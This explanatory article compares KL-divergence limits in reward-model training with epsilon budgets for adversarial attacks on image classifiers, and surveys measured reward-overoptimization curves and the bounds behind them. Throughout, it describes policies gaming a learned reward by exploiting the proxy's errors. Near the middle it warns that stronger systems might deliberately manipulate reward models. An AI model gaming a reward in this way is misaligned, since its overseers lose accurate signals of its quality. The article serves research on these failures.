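# Divergence penalties on a policy compared with adversarial perturbation budgets

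## Attack budgets and divergence budgets

Developers often train language models to produce responses that score well under a reward model, a second model that has learned from human judgments which of two responses people tend to prefer. Because the score only estimates what people want, developers usually limit how far training can move the language model from its starting point. They measure this distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and they cap it, penalize it, or stop training once it grows too large.

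Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers use a limit that looks similar to the divergence limit. They let an attacker alter a picture by a small amount, called epsilon, and measure how often the classifier still gives the right label. In both settings, a search looks for places where a learned model errs, and a single number limits how far the search may go. Classifiers do badly even when epsilon is very small, so the similarity is a reason to worry about relying on the divergence limit. That limit may keep training away from the reward model's errors, but it may also only delay their discovery or measure the wrong distance.

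### Attacks inside an epsilon-ball

An image classifier takes a picture, which a computer stores as a long list of colour values, and returns a label such as "frog". An adversarial attack adds a change δ to the picture x so that the label comes out wrong, while a person looking at x + δ still sees a frog. The usual rule lets the attacker choose any δ that satisfies

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

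which means that no single colour value may move by more than epsilon. All the pictures within that distance of x make up the epsilon-ball around it. (With distance measured this way the "ball" is really a cube, but the name has stuck.) Colour values normally run from 0 to 255, so papers give epsilon as a fraction of that range. At ε = 8/255 the attacker may shift every value in the picture by up to eight steps, in whichever direction does the most damage.

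Finding a damaging δ is not hard. The attacker works out how the classifier's loss, a number for how wrong its answer is, changes with each colour value. The attacker then takes a small step that raises the loss, pushes any value that has left the ball back to its edge, and repeats. This procedure, projected gradient descent, also supplies the standard defence, adversarial training. For each training picture an inner search looks for the worst δ in the ball, and an outer loop adjusts the classifier's weights θ to lower the loss at that worst point:

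$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(C_\theta(x+\delta),\,c\big)\Big]$$

Here C is the classifier, c the correct label and L the loss.

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, trained the same network with and without this defence, five times each. They then attacked the finished classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks, at several values of epsilon. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, the classifiers labelled these percentages correctly:

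| Epsilon | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.55 | 37.51 | 5.62 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial training | 83.85 | 80.07 | 75.96 | 66.31 | 45.52 |

A perturbation of 1/255 lowers the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 94% to 38%, and a perturbation of 4/255 lowers it to almost zero. Adversarial training recovers much of the lost accuracy but reduces accuracy on unperturbed images by nearly ten percentage points.

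Better defences exist, though none of them has closed the gap. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gathered 186 defended classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. After about a decade of work on defences, the most robust CIFAR-10 model among them labels 93.6% of clean pictures correctly, but only 75.28% when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range.

### Training against a learned reward

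For a language model, x is a prompt and y is a response. The policy π(y|x) is the model being optimized, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It starts as a copy of the reference model π_ref, usually a model already trained to imitate human text and demonstrations. The reward model assigns each response a number r(x, y), the proxy reward. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

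The true reward is what the designers want, and they can rarely compute it. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the example of "How helpful is this response?", an objective that a person has to assess with some careful checking, which is too slow and expensive to do at every training step. In experiments, researchers get around this by using a larger "gold" reward model in place of people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, so they could measure the "true" reward at any point in training.

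The distance between policy and reference model is the KL divergence,

$$K = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

K is the average, over responses written by the policy, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each response is under the policy than under the reference model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In practice, trainers also average over prompts. K is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every response, and infinite if the policy can give a response that the reference model could never produce.

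An example from OpenAI makes nats concrete. Suppose the new policy draws from the reference model repeatedly until a response lands in some chosen set, then returns that response. If a single draw lands in the set with probability q, the divergence is exactly log(1/q). If the set is the top 1% of the reference model's responses, under any ranking, the divergence is 4.6 nats. Ten nats correspond to a set that the reference model hits about once in 22,000 draws.

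Developers have a reason to keep K small besides errors in the reward. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, note that a small divergence implies that the policy largely keeps the reference model's capabilities. A model trained to write polite summaries, for example, may lose capabilities that the reward model doesn't measure if it drifts far from the reference model.

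### Caps and penalties

There are two standard ways to write the limit into the training objective. A cap asks for the highest expected proxy reward among all policies with K at or below some fixed number. A penalty subtracts a charge instead, and asks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \lambda K,$$

where the coefficient λ is the price of one nat in units of reward. The penalized problem has an exact solution:

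$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\lambda\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The denominator Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Written in terms of π*, the objective is λ log Z(x) minus λ times the KL divergence from π to π*. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

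The optimum is therefore a reweighted reference model. If one response scores a point higher than another, its odds against the other are multiplied by exp(1/λ), which is 2.7 at λ = 1 and about 22,000 at λ = 0.1. Responses that the reference model never gives keep zero probability whatever their score. Any other response can become more likely if its proxy reward is high enough, whether the response deserves that reward or the reward is an error.

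Capping the divergence leads to the same family of policies as penalizing it. Mroueh (2024) compares the two problems in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. The solution under a cap has the same exponential form, with λ set so that the divergence equals the cap. However, the two react differently when the reward model changes. Doubling every proxy reward leaves the capped optimum unchanged, because the ranking of policies by expected reward stays the same, but it moves the penalized optimum further from the reference policy, exactly as halving λ would. Under a penalty, the trainer fixes λ, and the divergence K depends on the rewards, so a reward model that wrongly gives some response an enormous score can also increase K. The cap resembles epsilon more closely than the penalty does. Stopping a run once K reaches a chosen value is a cruder way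 of imposing a cap.

### Best-of-n sampling

Developers can also optimize a proxy reward without any further training. In best-of-n sampling they draw n responses from the reference model and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. This procedure defines a new policy, and the number n sets how far it lies from the reference model:

$$K = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Each response has a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the reference model's output that scores no higher. The rank of a single draw is uniformly distributed, while the rank of the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density, log n + (n−1)·E[log u]. For the best of n draws, the average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n.

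The formula gives 1.84 nats for n = 16, 5.91 for n = 1,000, and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Each doubling of n adds roughly 0.7 nats, so the number of responses needed grows exponentially with the divergence. OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. To reach the same divergence, best-of-n would have to generate about 60,000 responses for each one it returns.

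For several years papers used the formula as an equality. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is an upper bound and gave a simple counterexample to equality, in which a model has two possible outputs, each with probability one half, and the reward favours the second. Best-of-n returns the second output with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. The divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, because the policy can at most double the probability of either output. But the formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and grows without limit as n increases.

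The problem is that the derivation treats the rank u as continuous, but in the two-output model u takes only two values. Mroueh shows that the formula is exact if there are infinitely many possible responses, each response has a different reward, and the reward distribution is continuous and strictly increasing. A language model with a length limit can produce only finitely many responses, so for such a model the formula is, strictly speaking, always a bound.

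The formula for best-of-n divergence is an upper bound, and how loose it is depends on the probability of the most likely response. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no response has a probability above p, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n−1)p. At n = 16 this is 480p, which is negligible for all but very short responses. At n = 60,000 it is about 7.2 billion times p, so the error is guaranteed to be below one nat only if every response has a probability below about one in seven billion. Paragraphs of free text plausibly meet that condition, but one-word answers certainly do not. Once n is large enough that the top-scoring response appears in nearly every batch, extra samples rarely change which response is selected, and the real divergence levels off. A graph that uses the formula to place best-of-n policies may then show them further from the reference model than they are.

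### The comparison, role by role

With both limits defined, the parts of one problem line up with the parts of the other.

| Role | Attack on a classifier | Optimization of a learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Model with exploitable errors | Image classifier | Reward model |
| Searcher | Attacker | Reinforcement learning or best-of-n |
| Starting point | Original picture | Reference model |
| What moves | Colour values of one picture | Probabilities of responses |
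| What the search raises | Classifier's loss | Proxy reward |
| What ought to count | Label a person would give | True reward |
| Limit | Epsilon, the largest change to any value | K, the average log ratio in nats |

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay by the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI, bases its argument on this likeness. It divides an AI project into a main system, which acts in the world, and helper systems, such as reward models, which train or check it. Researchers keep finding attacks on nearly every kind of learned model, so FAR.AI argues that they should expect helpers to have exploitable errors too, and that training a main system on a helper's score puts it under direct pressure to find them. The "adversary" need not be malicious and may just be gradient descent, the routine that adjusts the policy's weights. In a table of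 risks that it calls subjective, FAR.AI rates reinforcement learning on a learned reward model as high-risk and plain imitation of human demonstrations as low to medium. It also observes that even reward models that developers update with fresh human feedback give high scores to some gibberish, and that this is why training needs a KL term.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) doubt that a KL limit can control an advanced agent. One reader pointed out on a forum that their experiment resembles work on adversarial examples, in which researchers train an adversary to maximize some function while it stays within a small distance of a real image. In the experiment, the function is a faulty reward model, and KL divergence from the base model replaces distance from the image. Gao and colleagues had earlier come close to the same idea, describing KL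 as "a resource to be spent" and warning that very small but well-aimed perturbations of a policy could change its behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

The table does not cover defense. Adversarial training alternates between searching for images that fool the classifier and updating the classifier to resist them. Ordinary reward optimization only searches, because the reward model usually stays frozen while the policy trains against it. In this respect, the reward model is like an undefended classifier, unless the developers collect new judgments partway through training to update it.

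### Where the two budgets differ

Epsilon is an assumption about somebody else. RobustBench tests CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 and ImageNet models at 4/255, which lets researchers compare defences, but no real attacker has agreed to those numbers. An attacker may rotate the picture, or put a sticker on the object before anyone photographs it, and then the ball has nothing to do with the case. Even the usual justification, that people cannot see changes this small, is shaky. Redgrave and Czajka showed 330 people a mixture of clean and altered bird photographs and asked which ones someone had tampered with. The participants mostly missed the smallest changes, but they caught a majority of those at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255. (They knew what to look for, so a casual viewer would presumably do worse.)

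The trainer, by contrast, chooses K. The optimizer runs on the trainer's own computers, so the trainer can estimate the divergence at every step and end the run if it reaches the cap. The analogy hides this advantage over the classifier's position. A limit the trainer can enforce is more useful than a guess about an opponent, provided that it limits the right thing and someone knows what value to choose.

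The limits also differ in what they cover. Epsilon limits the change to every colour value in every picture, while K limits an average over responses and, in practice, over prompts too. A policy can match the reference model on 99 prompts, diverge from it by 100 nats on the hundredth, and still average one nat. The fact that an average allows such large individual departures is a large part of the case against KL as a measure. A closer counterpart to epsilon would bound the probability ratio π/π_ref separately for each response. Best-of-n satisfies such a bound, since no response can become more than n times as likely as it was under the reference model. The penalized optimum has no bound fixed in advance, because its ratio grows exponentially with the proxy reward.

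The two budgets differ most in what lies inside the limit. Researchers choose epsilon so that the right answer stays the same throughout the ball. A picture of a frog, for example, still shows a frog after its pixels are slightly altered. The only things worth finding inside the ball are therefore the model's mistakes. A larger ball contains every smaller one, so the worst case can only stay the same or get worse as epsilon grows, and any defender would reduce epsilon to zero if that were possible. *TAME* (2026), a defence for models that link pictures with text, reports that accuracy under attack, averaged over eleven datasets with four steps of adaptation to each input, falls from 53.1% at 1/255 to 45.1% at 2/255 and 28.8% at 4/255.

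A divergence budget differs from an attack budget because the true reward also changes within it, usually for the better at first. Even a small divergence can help. OpenAI reports that best-of-4 sampling, which diverges from the reference model by at most 0.64 nats, significantly improved the answers of WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that browses the web to answer questions, according to human judges. Enlarging the budget can only raise the best attainable proxy reward, by the same nesting argument that makes attacks worse under a larger attack budget. No such argument applies to the true reward, which first rises and then falls in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Setting the divergence budget K to zero would prevent any exploitation of the reward, but it would also leave the reference model unchanged.

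## What the measured overoptimization curves show

Most of the evidence on divergence budgets comes from overoptimization curves, which plot true reward against distance from the reference model. Gao and colleagues published the first systematic set of these curves in 2022, and most later measurements use the same design.

### A reward model in place of people

The experiment used the same setting as InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 models to follow written instructions. The gold reward model, which stood in for people, came from that project and had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).

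Gao and colleagues generated pairs of responses to the same prompts and always labeled the response with the higher gold model score as preferred. This gave 100,000 synthetic comparisons without label noise. They held out 10% for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The smallest proxy was two thousand times smaller than the gold model.

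The researchers then optimized language models against each proxy and recorded the gold score along the way. Most of these policies had 1.2 billion parameters, and a few had 6 billion. Some of the curves come from best-of-n sampling, and the others from reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in many small steps. The KL penalty was zero in every reinforcement learning run except those that tested the penalty itself. The researchers shifted the scores to give the initial policy an average of zero. They also scaled the gold scores to a variance of one, so a gold score of 1 means a gain of one standard deviation over the initial policy's average.

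In one example from the experiment, a 12-million-parameter proxy selected answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 it selected "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At both n = 100 and n = 1,000 it selected a muddled description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it selected an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored even higher than the sponge. The gold score for a single prompt can fluctuate like this, and the curves become smooth only after averaging over many prompts.

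### Two fitted curves

On average, the gold score rose at first and later fell. With d = √K, Gao and colleagues found that one formula described best-of-n and a slightly different one described reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

R is the gain in true reward over the initial policy. The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α measures how much early divergence raises true reward, and β measures how fast that benefit shrinks as the policy moves further from the initial policy.

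It may seem odd to measure distance by the square root of K, but a short calculation explains it. Take the penalized optimum, which multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/λ) and then rescales, and write t for 1/λ. When t is small, the factor is roughly 1 + t·r. The average true reward r* then rises by about t·Cov(r, r*), where Cov is the covariance under the reference model, and the divergence is about t²·Var(r)/2. The gain grows in proportion to t and the divergence in proportion to t², so the gain grows with the square root of the divergence:

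$$\text{gain} \approx \sqrt{2}\;\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r, r^*)}{\sigma_r}\; d$$

Here σ_r is the standard deviation of the proxy reward. If the true reward is measured in its own standard deviations, the slope is √2 times the correlation between proxy and true reward, so it can't exceed about 1.41. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) derive a second term, proportional to d², in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. The result has the same form as the best-of-n formula, but the theorem covers only small divergences and an exponential reweighting of responses.

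The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the starting point, because its slope grows without limit as d approaches zero, whereas the calculation above gives a finite slope. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this. They tried formulas with a finite slope at zero, but one made substantially worse predictions at large divergences, and another needed an extra constant.

The evidence for the best-of-n formula is stronger than for the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it accurately predicted their later results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). For reinforcement learning, they fitted the constants to the early part of each curve and checked them against the later part. This is a weaker test because they had chosen the formula after looking at the curves.

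The constants also vary smoothly with the size of the proxy. In reinforcement learning, the same α fit every proxy size, while β fell as the proxy grew, so larger proxies let the policy move further from its starting point before the true reward began to fall. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, whatever their size.

Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants to different kinds of error. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for noise, but the expected true reward still rises with the proxy score. Noise of this kind can lower α, but it can't make the true reward fall. They think the fall comes mainly from responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy trained on data in which longer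 answers were better may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. This account fits the curves, but the experiment didn't measure the two kinds of error separately.

### Where the curves peak and where the gain is gone

Each formula implies a best divergence and a divergence at which the policy is back where it started. For best-of-n, the slope of αd − βd² is α − 2βd, which is zero at

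$$d_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but that is the value of d at the peak, and the maximum score is α²/4β. The gain returns to zero when α − βd = 0, at d = α/β. This is twice the value of d at the peak, and because K is the square of d, the divergence is four times as large.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero at

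$$d_{\text{peak}} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\right), \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \beta\, d_{\text{peak}}.$$

The gain falls to zero when log d = α/β. By then, d has grown by a factor of e since the peak, and the divergence by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

The constants drop out if the distance is a multiple of the peak's distance. With x = d/d_peak, the share of the peak gain that remains is 2x − x² for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning:

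| K as a multiple of K at the peak | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 75% | 91% | 100% | 83% | 0% | −195% |
| Reinforcement learning | 85% | 95% | 100% | 92% | 61% | 0% |

Both curves are fairly flat around the peak, so a trainer who stops at half or twice the peak's divergence loses less than a fifth of the average gain. Stopping too early loses less than stopping too late by the same factor. A quarter of the peak's divergence gives at least three quarters of the gain.

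Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. (These values are invented to give round numbers.) The gain peaks at one standard deviation of the gold score when d = 2, which is 4 nats and takes about 150 samples. At 10 nats, or about 60,000 samples, the gain has shrunk to 0.66. By the formula, the gain falls to zero at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples for every response returned.

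For reinforcement learning, α = 1 and β = 0.5 put the peak at 7.4 nats, with a gain of 1.36, and the point of no gain at 55 nats. The peak's location is sensitive to the constants because it depends exponentially on α/β. Lowering β to 0.45 would move the peak to 11.5 nats. In the best-of-n example, the same 10% reduction in β would move the peak only from 4 to 4.9 nats.

The point of no gain, at 16 nats, is not a reliable safety margin because it is extrapolated from Gao and colleagues' best-of-n data, which end at 10 nats. The formula must also fail eventually, since it falls without limit while the real curve has to level off. With enormous n, best-of-n keeps returning the response the proxy scores highest, and that response has a fixed true reward. The curve could level off above zero or far below it, and the fit can't determine which.

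### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning at equal divergence

Reinforcement learning diverges far more than best-of-n to achieve the same result. In the curves measured by Gao and colleagues, both the improvement and the later decline occur at much larger divergences with PPO than with best-of-n.

Best-of-n always draws from the reference model, so its divergence grows only slowly as n increases. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced, and without a penalty, K grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that growth may come from policy changes that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score.

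Human judgments support the same conclusion. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, compared PPO and best-of-n policies that had the same average proxy reward. Human labelers rated them similar in quality, but the PPO policy was further from the reference model.

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more alike when Gao and colleagues plot the gold score against the proxy score, without KL divergence. In that plot, reinforcement learning starts with a somewhat larger gap between proxy and gold but peaks at a higher gold score. They conclude that KL divergence can't be used to compare amounts of optimization across methods. A budget of 6 nats therefore means little unless the optimization method is also given, and a value that worked for best-of-n doesn't carry over to PPO.

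Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is surprising because a larger policy might find the proxy's errors sooner and so peak at a smaller divergence. The larger policy gained less from optimization, having started from a higher score. The result held with proxies of 12 million and 3 billion parameters.

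The paper acknowledges that two model sizes are weak evidence for a trend, and both models are tiny by current standards. It also warns that its policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for systems that can. The finding is reassuring about models somewhat larger than those tested, but it doesn't support much confidence about the strongest models of 2026.

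### What the penalty adds

The curves above come from runs without a KL penalty, so they show what happens as divergence grows freely. A penalty could help by stopping the policy before it diverges too far, which would leave the curve unchanged, or it could raise the curve by steering the policy towards better responses at the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues tested this with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, varying the penalty coefficient λ across runs. Runs with a larger λ settled at a smaller divergence, but the gold score at any given divergence was the same whatever the penalty. In this experiment, the penalty therefore had the same effect on the true reward as early stopping. If that holds in general, a trainer could replace the penalty with a stopping rule without losing true reward, which is one reason critics see the budget as a mere delay.

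At a given divergence, penalized runs reached higher proxy scores than unpenalized runs but no measurably higher gold scores, so the gap between proxy and gold was larger. Someone who watched only the proxy would wrongly conclude that the penalty had made the policy better. The higher proxy scores make sense if some of the divergence in unpenalized runs does not raise proxy reward. The exact solution of the penalized problem has the highest proxy reward possible at its divergence, and a penalty presumably brings a run closer to that optimum.

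Gao and colleagues caution that they saw some evidence that this result is particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a trainer chooses before a run. They used mostly default settings for PPO. PPO also keeps each new policy close to a recent one, which slows the drift from the initial policy. They report that this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and that they don't know why.

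Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried a range of penalties in a similar experiment with open models. With a single proxy, they needed a coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, which significantly lowered the policy's final true reward. A coefficient of 0.01 gave the best final result, even though it allowed some overoptimization. Early stopping could produce the same pattern, because a limit tight enough to prevent any decline in true reward also prevents some of the gain.

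Coste and colleagues got a better tradeoff by changing the reward. They trained five proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores cautiously, either by taking the lowest or by subtracting an amount that grew with their disagreement. With either rule, a divergence penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented overoptimization without noticeably reducing performance. Without any penalty, the cautious scores reduced overoptimization under PPO but did not eliminate it, so the small penalty also helped.

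More recent experiments have also found gains from sources other than a larger penalty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) varies the KL coefficient for a one-billion-parameter policy that summarizes Reddit posts. Larger coefficients kept divergence lower but restricted exploration. The paper's own method, SignCert-PO, suppresses updates where the reward model looks unreliable, and it reached the highest peak in gold reward at a moderate divergence. The paper argues that a KL penalty controls how far a policy moves and treats all directions alike, while SignCert-PO controls the direction.

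Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the divergence penalty with a penalty on the size of the training gradient. They reason that a proxy's errors are often narrow spikes, where a small change in the response produces a large change in the score, and that large gradients indicate such spikes. The method outperformed a KL penalty across their experiments, with a higher GPT-judged win rate in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their theory doesn't cover errors spread over a broad region of responses, because these don't produce spikes.

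A penalty can also do harm when the reference model is worse than what training would reach. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies tasks where an automatic checker accepts or rejects each answer, and some accepted answers are hacks. In one setting, raising the KL penalty coefficient to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Among the answers that the checker accepts, the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model's mixture of honest and hacked answers, which training without the penalty would have improved on in this case.

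The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, though training may take more steps to reach that distance. This contradicts Gao and colleagues, who found no such effect on gold reward. The experiments by Coste and colleagues and the SignCert-PO experiment don't clearly support the textbook either, because they mainly show that the policy moves less. A penalty might still improve the curve under other settings, a possibility Gao and colleagues leave open. So far, the measured improvements at a given divergence have come from better rewards or better-aimed updates.

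### Training without a separate reward model

Developers can skip the reward model and train the policy directly on human comparisons. The policy that solves the penalized problem for a reward r is a reweighted reference model, and the relation also works in reverse. Up to a constant for each prompt, every policy is the optimal one for the reward

$$r_\pi(x,y) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

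A direct alignment algorithm adjusts the policy until the implicit reward is higher for the responses people preferred than for the ones they rejected. The best-known example is direct preference optimization (DPO). Two others, IPO and SLiC, use different formulas to penalize wrong rankings.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether the familiar curve appears even with these methods, which seem to leave no proxy to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using about 92,000 human comparisons. They ran all three algorithms with seven values of λ for one pass through the data. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with ones written by people, and the models' win rate stood in for the true reward.

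The win rate rose with divergence and then fell, as the gold score had in reinforcement learning. With a loose penalty, the best result often came after only a quarter of the data. Further training increased the divergence and made the summaries worse, even though the remaining comparisons were all human judgments that the model had not yet seen.

The models with one billion parameters reached high divergences and overoptimized almost at once, while the largest ones overoptimized less and, with IPO, showed little or no decline. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly affected the peak, because in a direct alignment algorithm the policy is also the implicit reward model. A larger policy therefore brings a larger reward model with it, and Gao and colleagues also found that larger reward models are less prone to overoptimization.

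Rafailov and colleagues explain how exploitation can occur without a separate proxy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and one person preferred the first to the second while another preferred the second to the first. DPO's loss is lowest when the implicit rewards of those two responses are equal. A policy that gives each of them half the probability meets that condition, but so does one that takes probability away from both equally and puts nearly all of it on the third response, which nobody has rated. Both policies fit the comparisons equally well, and real preference data cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses. In a small artificial task, all three algorithms moved substantial probability onto responses outside the data.

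Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the win rates well, with a typical error half that of a quadratic in K. But their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, did about as well. These data therefore support a curve that rises and falls, with d as a convenient scale, but they aren't enough to distinguish the two formulas.

The good fit also doesn't show that KL divergence causes the decline, because a formula with two free constants can match many curves that rise and then fall. *RePO* (2025), a paper on an alignment method that uses no reference model, replaces d in the same formula with the average gap in implicit reward between preferred and rejected responses, and reports an accurate fit too.

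### Replications and human judgments

The rise and fall has appeared in several independent experiments. Coste and colleagues used a policy of 1.4 billion parameters and a gold model of 7 billion, and reversed a quarter of the comparisons because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. They found overoptimization with both best-of-n and PPO. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the downward-bending curve with another family of models, averaged over three runs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the largest gold model so far, with 70 billion parameters, and relates the achievable gain to both the divergence budget and the amount of comparison data.

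The curves in these experiments have the same shape, but the number of nats at the peak does not transfer from one experiment to another. Coste and colleagues cut off their PPO plots at a divergence of 150, on a different scale from their best-of-n plots. For PPO, they estimated the divergence as half the average squared log ratio, which is close to the true value when the policy has barely moved but can be far off when it has moved a long way. A trainer who copies a budget from a published graph therefore needs to use the same estimator.

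The more serious limitation is that in nearly all of these curves the "true" reward comes from a gold model, which imperfectly copies human judgment. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), a gold model with 8 billion parameters agreed with human preferences in 75.2% of held-out comparisons. That is respectable, given how often people disagree with one another, but it still differed from the recorded human choice in about a quarter of cases.

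Some measurements use human judgments of quality. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* ran best-of-n with up to 2,048 samples, or 6.6 nats, against three learned reward models and against ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. The summaries chosen by ROUGE were significantly worse than those chosen by the reward models, and their quality declined after much less optimization. So the decline also occurs when people judge quality, and it starts earlier with a poor proxy, as the synthetic curves would predict.

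Choi and colleagues predict curves of human-rated quality before any optimization. Using collections of texts that several people had rated, they estimated the two constants from 30% of the items and predicted how average quality would change if a proxy reweighted the rest. The predictions were more accurate than simpler ones that ignored the second constant or assumed no gain. However, they tested the predictions only up to 0.10 nats, and picking the better of two responses can produce a divergence of up to 0.19 nats. At such small divergences, the second constant can show the gain beginning to level off, but it can't predict where quality peaks or how steeply it falls. In a small experiment with DPO training, the gain was about half what the idealized reweighting would give at the same divergence.

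A curve drawn with a gold model also leaves out errors in human judgment. It measures how badly the proxy copies the gold model, on the assumption that the gold model is right. In real training the comparisons come from people, who may prefer a response because it looks correct when it isn't. Gao and colleagues consider this omission the main limitation of their experiment. A policy at the peak of a gold-model curve could already be exploiting mistakes that the gold model shares with the people who trained it.

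## The view that the budget is a real safeguard

The case for treating the budget as a safeguard rests on mathematical limits that hold for every policy within the budget, however the optimizer found it. An overoptimization curve shows only what happened in particular runs, and a stronger optimizer or a worse proxy could produce a steeper fall in true reward. Two results follow from a single inequality. The first caps how far the true reward can move within K nats, and the second shows that a KL penalty already protects the policy against a specific set of errors in the proxy.

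### How far the true reward can move

Write r* for the true reward of a response and m for its average under the reference model. The main premise is that r* is sub-Gaussian under the reference model with scale σ. Roughly, its extreme values are no more common than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The exact condition is that for every number t, positive or negative,

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{t(r^*-m)}\big] \le \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

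Mroueh shows that every policy at divergence K then satisfies

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r^*]\,\big| \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

The proof needs only the entropy inequality, which holds for any function f of the response:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[f] \le K + \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{f}\big].$$

It follows from the exact solution of the penalized problem, whose objective can never exceed λ log Z. Here f is the reward and λ = 1. Now let f be t(m − r*) with t positive, so that its average under the policy is t times the loss of true reward. The sub-Gaussian condition bounds the logarithm by t²σ²/2, and dividing by t gives

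$$\text{loss} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Replacing f with −f gives the same bound on gains. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses this argument to bound the gain when gold rewards are normally distributed.

At K = 2 nats the true reward can move by at most 2σ, and at K = 10 by about 4.5σ. If rewards are normally distributed, a loss of 2σ would make the policy's average response as bad as the reference model's worst 2%, and a loss of 4.5σ would make it as bad as the worst one in 250,000. So the limit is informative at K = 2 but very loose at K = 10. Nobody can tighten it without further assumptions, because with normal rewards a policy trained to minimize the true reward reaches it exactly.

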